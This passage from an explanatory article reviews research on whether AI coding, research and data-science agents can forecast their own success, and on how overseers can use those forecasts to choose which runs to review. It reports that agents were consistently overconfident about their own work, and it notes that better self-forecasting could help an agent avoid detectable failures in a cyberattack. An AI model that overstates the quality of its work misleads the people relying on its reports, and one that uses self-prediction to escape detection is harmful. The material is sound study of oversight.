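Recalibration would stop the 50 bad patches from going through, but the team would have to read every patch. GPT's forecasts barely separated good patches from bad ones, so nearly all the recalibrated forecasts would be fairly close to its success rate of 35%, and none would reach 0.7. Reading every patch is the right decision when the forecasts are this uninformative, but it saves no time.

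Recalibration can't better separate successful patches from failed ones because, as with a classifier's scores, it leaves them in the same order. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports an extreme case. On Python tasks, recalibrated token probabilities from DeepSeek-Coder, a small open-weight model, had a calibration error of only 0.002 but an ROC area of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A method that uses the network's internal numbers raised the area to 0.78, with a calibration error of 0.040, but a team that rents a commercial model can't see its internal numbers.

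### Forecasts by the agent that did the work

The reviewer in that study judged someone else's patch without running it. Agents that rate their own work as they go can be much better at ranking successes above failures, at least once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, with up to 80 web searches and page visits for each, and state their confidence at every step. The ROC area for their final confidence ratings averaged 0.85.

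Halfway through, it was no higher than 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, the agent dropped a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so its earlier confidence was about a plan it later gave up. In their experiments, restarting when the final confidence was low gave more right answers, for similar effort, than interrupting an agent midway.

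The final estimates were still much too high, averaging 65% when about 31% of runs succeeded. They were useful for choosing which runs to review if the threshold was high enough. On average, 62 runs in 100 failed. A person who reviewed every run below 90% confidence would read about 54 of the 100 and find about 47 of the failures, while 54 runs chosen at random would contain about 33. At an 80% threshold, the person would read only about 30 runs, nearly all of them failures, but would miss more than half of the failures.

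These questions have short answers that an agent can check against every clue, so it may often be able to tell whether its answer is right. A code patch has to pass tests the agent may never see. That can't be the full explanation, because three of the models also predicted their success well on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with ROC areas of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. There the agent could run commands and see what happened, which the reviewer in the SWE-bench Pro study could not.

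However, an agent may still forecast its success poorly while doing the work itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to forecast their success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that OpenAI has also since found to be flawed. All ten were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first step, and reasoning models were no better than the others.

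Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas forecasts in the SWE-bench Pro study fell. The prompts may explain the difference, since the reviewer in the SWE-bench Pro study was told to look for signs of confusion in another copy's work, while the Sonnet models were rating their own progress.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how agents act on their own forecasts. They offered a model nine programming jobs in turn, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Taking every job would therefore earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models took too many jobs. After seeing some of their own failures, several Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 declined more jobs and earned more. They got hardly any better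 at telling which jobs they could do, so most of the gain came from general caution. GPT-4.1 kept taking jobs and earned about nothing. Telling an agent how its past work turned out may therefore help some models and not others.

Barkan and colleagues point out that better forecasts would also make an agent more dangerous in the wrong hands. A failed step in a cyberattack can give the attacker away, and an agent that could predict its own failures might avoid such steps.

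### When the request is the problem

An agent may have low confidence because the job is hard or because the request is vague, and a single score doesn't show which. If the job is hard, a person should check the result. If the request is vague, it is better for the agent to ask the user what they want before doing the work.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give numerical ratings of their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at each step. If the uncertainty rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and removed a detail, such as the product's colour, from half of the tasks. An agent that asked about one of these tasks received the full request and carried on.

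He scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of vague requests that the agent asked about, and has a maximum of 1. In the household, the average F1 was 36% higher than with the better of two methods that used a single confidence number. Scores varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15, because GPT-5.1 asked about one vague request in ten. In the household, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary, but it asked about fewer than half of the vague requests.

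Giving the second number slightly lowered the agents' average success rate, which was 27.0% across all the tests, compared with 28.6% for agents that gave one number and did not keep a record of it. Matsnev thinks the extra assessment uses up reasoning that the task needs. The gaps in these requests were artificial, and real users may leave out things that are harder to notice.

The agents remained overconfident about their actions with every method. Matsnev also found that a high ROC area can be misleading. Multiplying together the confidence from each step ranked GPT-5.1's household runs with areas between 0.90 and 0.96, but using random numbers instead of the confidence scores gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs took more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a lower result, so an overseer could have ranked the runs as well by counting steps.

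### Work without an answer key

Programming tasks have tests, but a data analysis often has no answer to check against. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether an agent's conclusions were stable. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 datasets 100 times each, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as extra columns of irrelevant data. Each dataset came with a yes-or-no question, which the agent answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

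A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual numbers (rank correlation 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find, the correlation was 0.18. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, so the agent was hedging, whereas the coding agents had been too sure.

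A single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets, but the full set of runs did not support a "yes" for six of them. An overseer would therefore learn more by repeating the analysis than by asking the agent how sure it is. Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. Repeating the analysis doesn't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, so Rewolinski and colleagues also compared each set of answers with the answers to shuffled data.

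### Newer models

Newer agents solve more tasks, but that doesn't mean they forecast better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents how long a task would take them, which is a different question from whether they will succeed. In preliminary tests where agents had to rebuild programs without seeing the source code, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked fairly accurate, but GPT-5.5 took under 18. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not consistently forecast better when they could first read the documentation or explore the program.

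Opus 5 scored about 97% on these tasks. A model that scores this high has almost no room for overconfidence, even if it can't tell its good work from its bad work.

A higher success rate can make a review threshold less useful. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 patches are good, and it gives every patch an 80% chance of success. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a team that skips review for forecasts of 70% or higher would review none of the patches and let through all 20 bad ones.

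Training might improve the ranking, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work on rewarding models for accurate confidence has dealt with single outputs, not with whether an agent succeeds at a long task. Long tasks also provide less to learn from, since an hour of work may yield only one success or failure.
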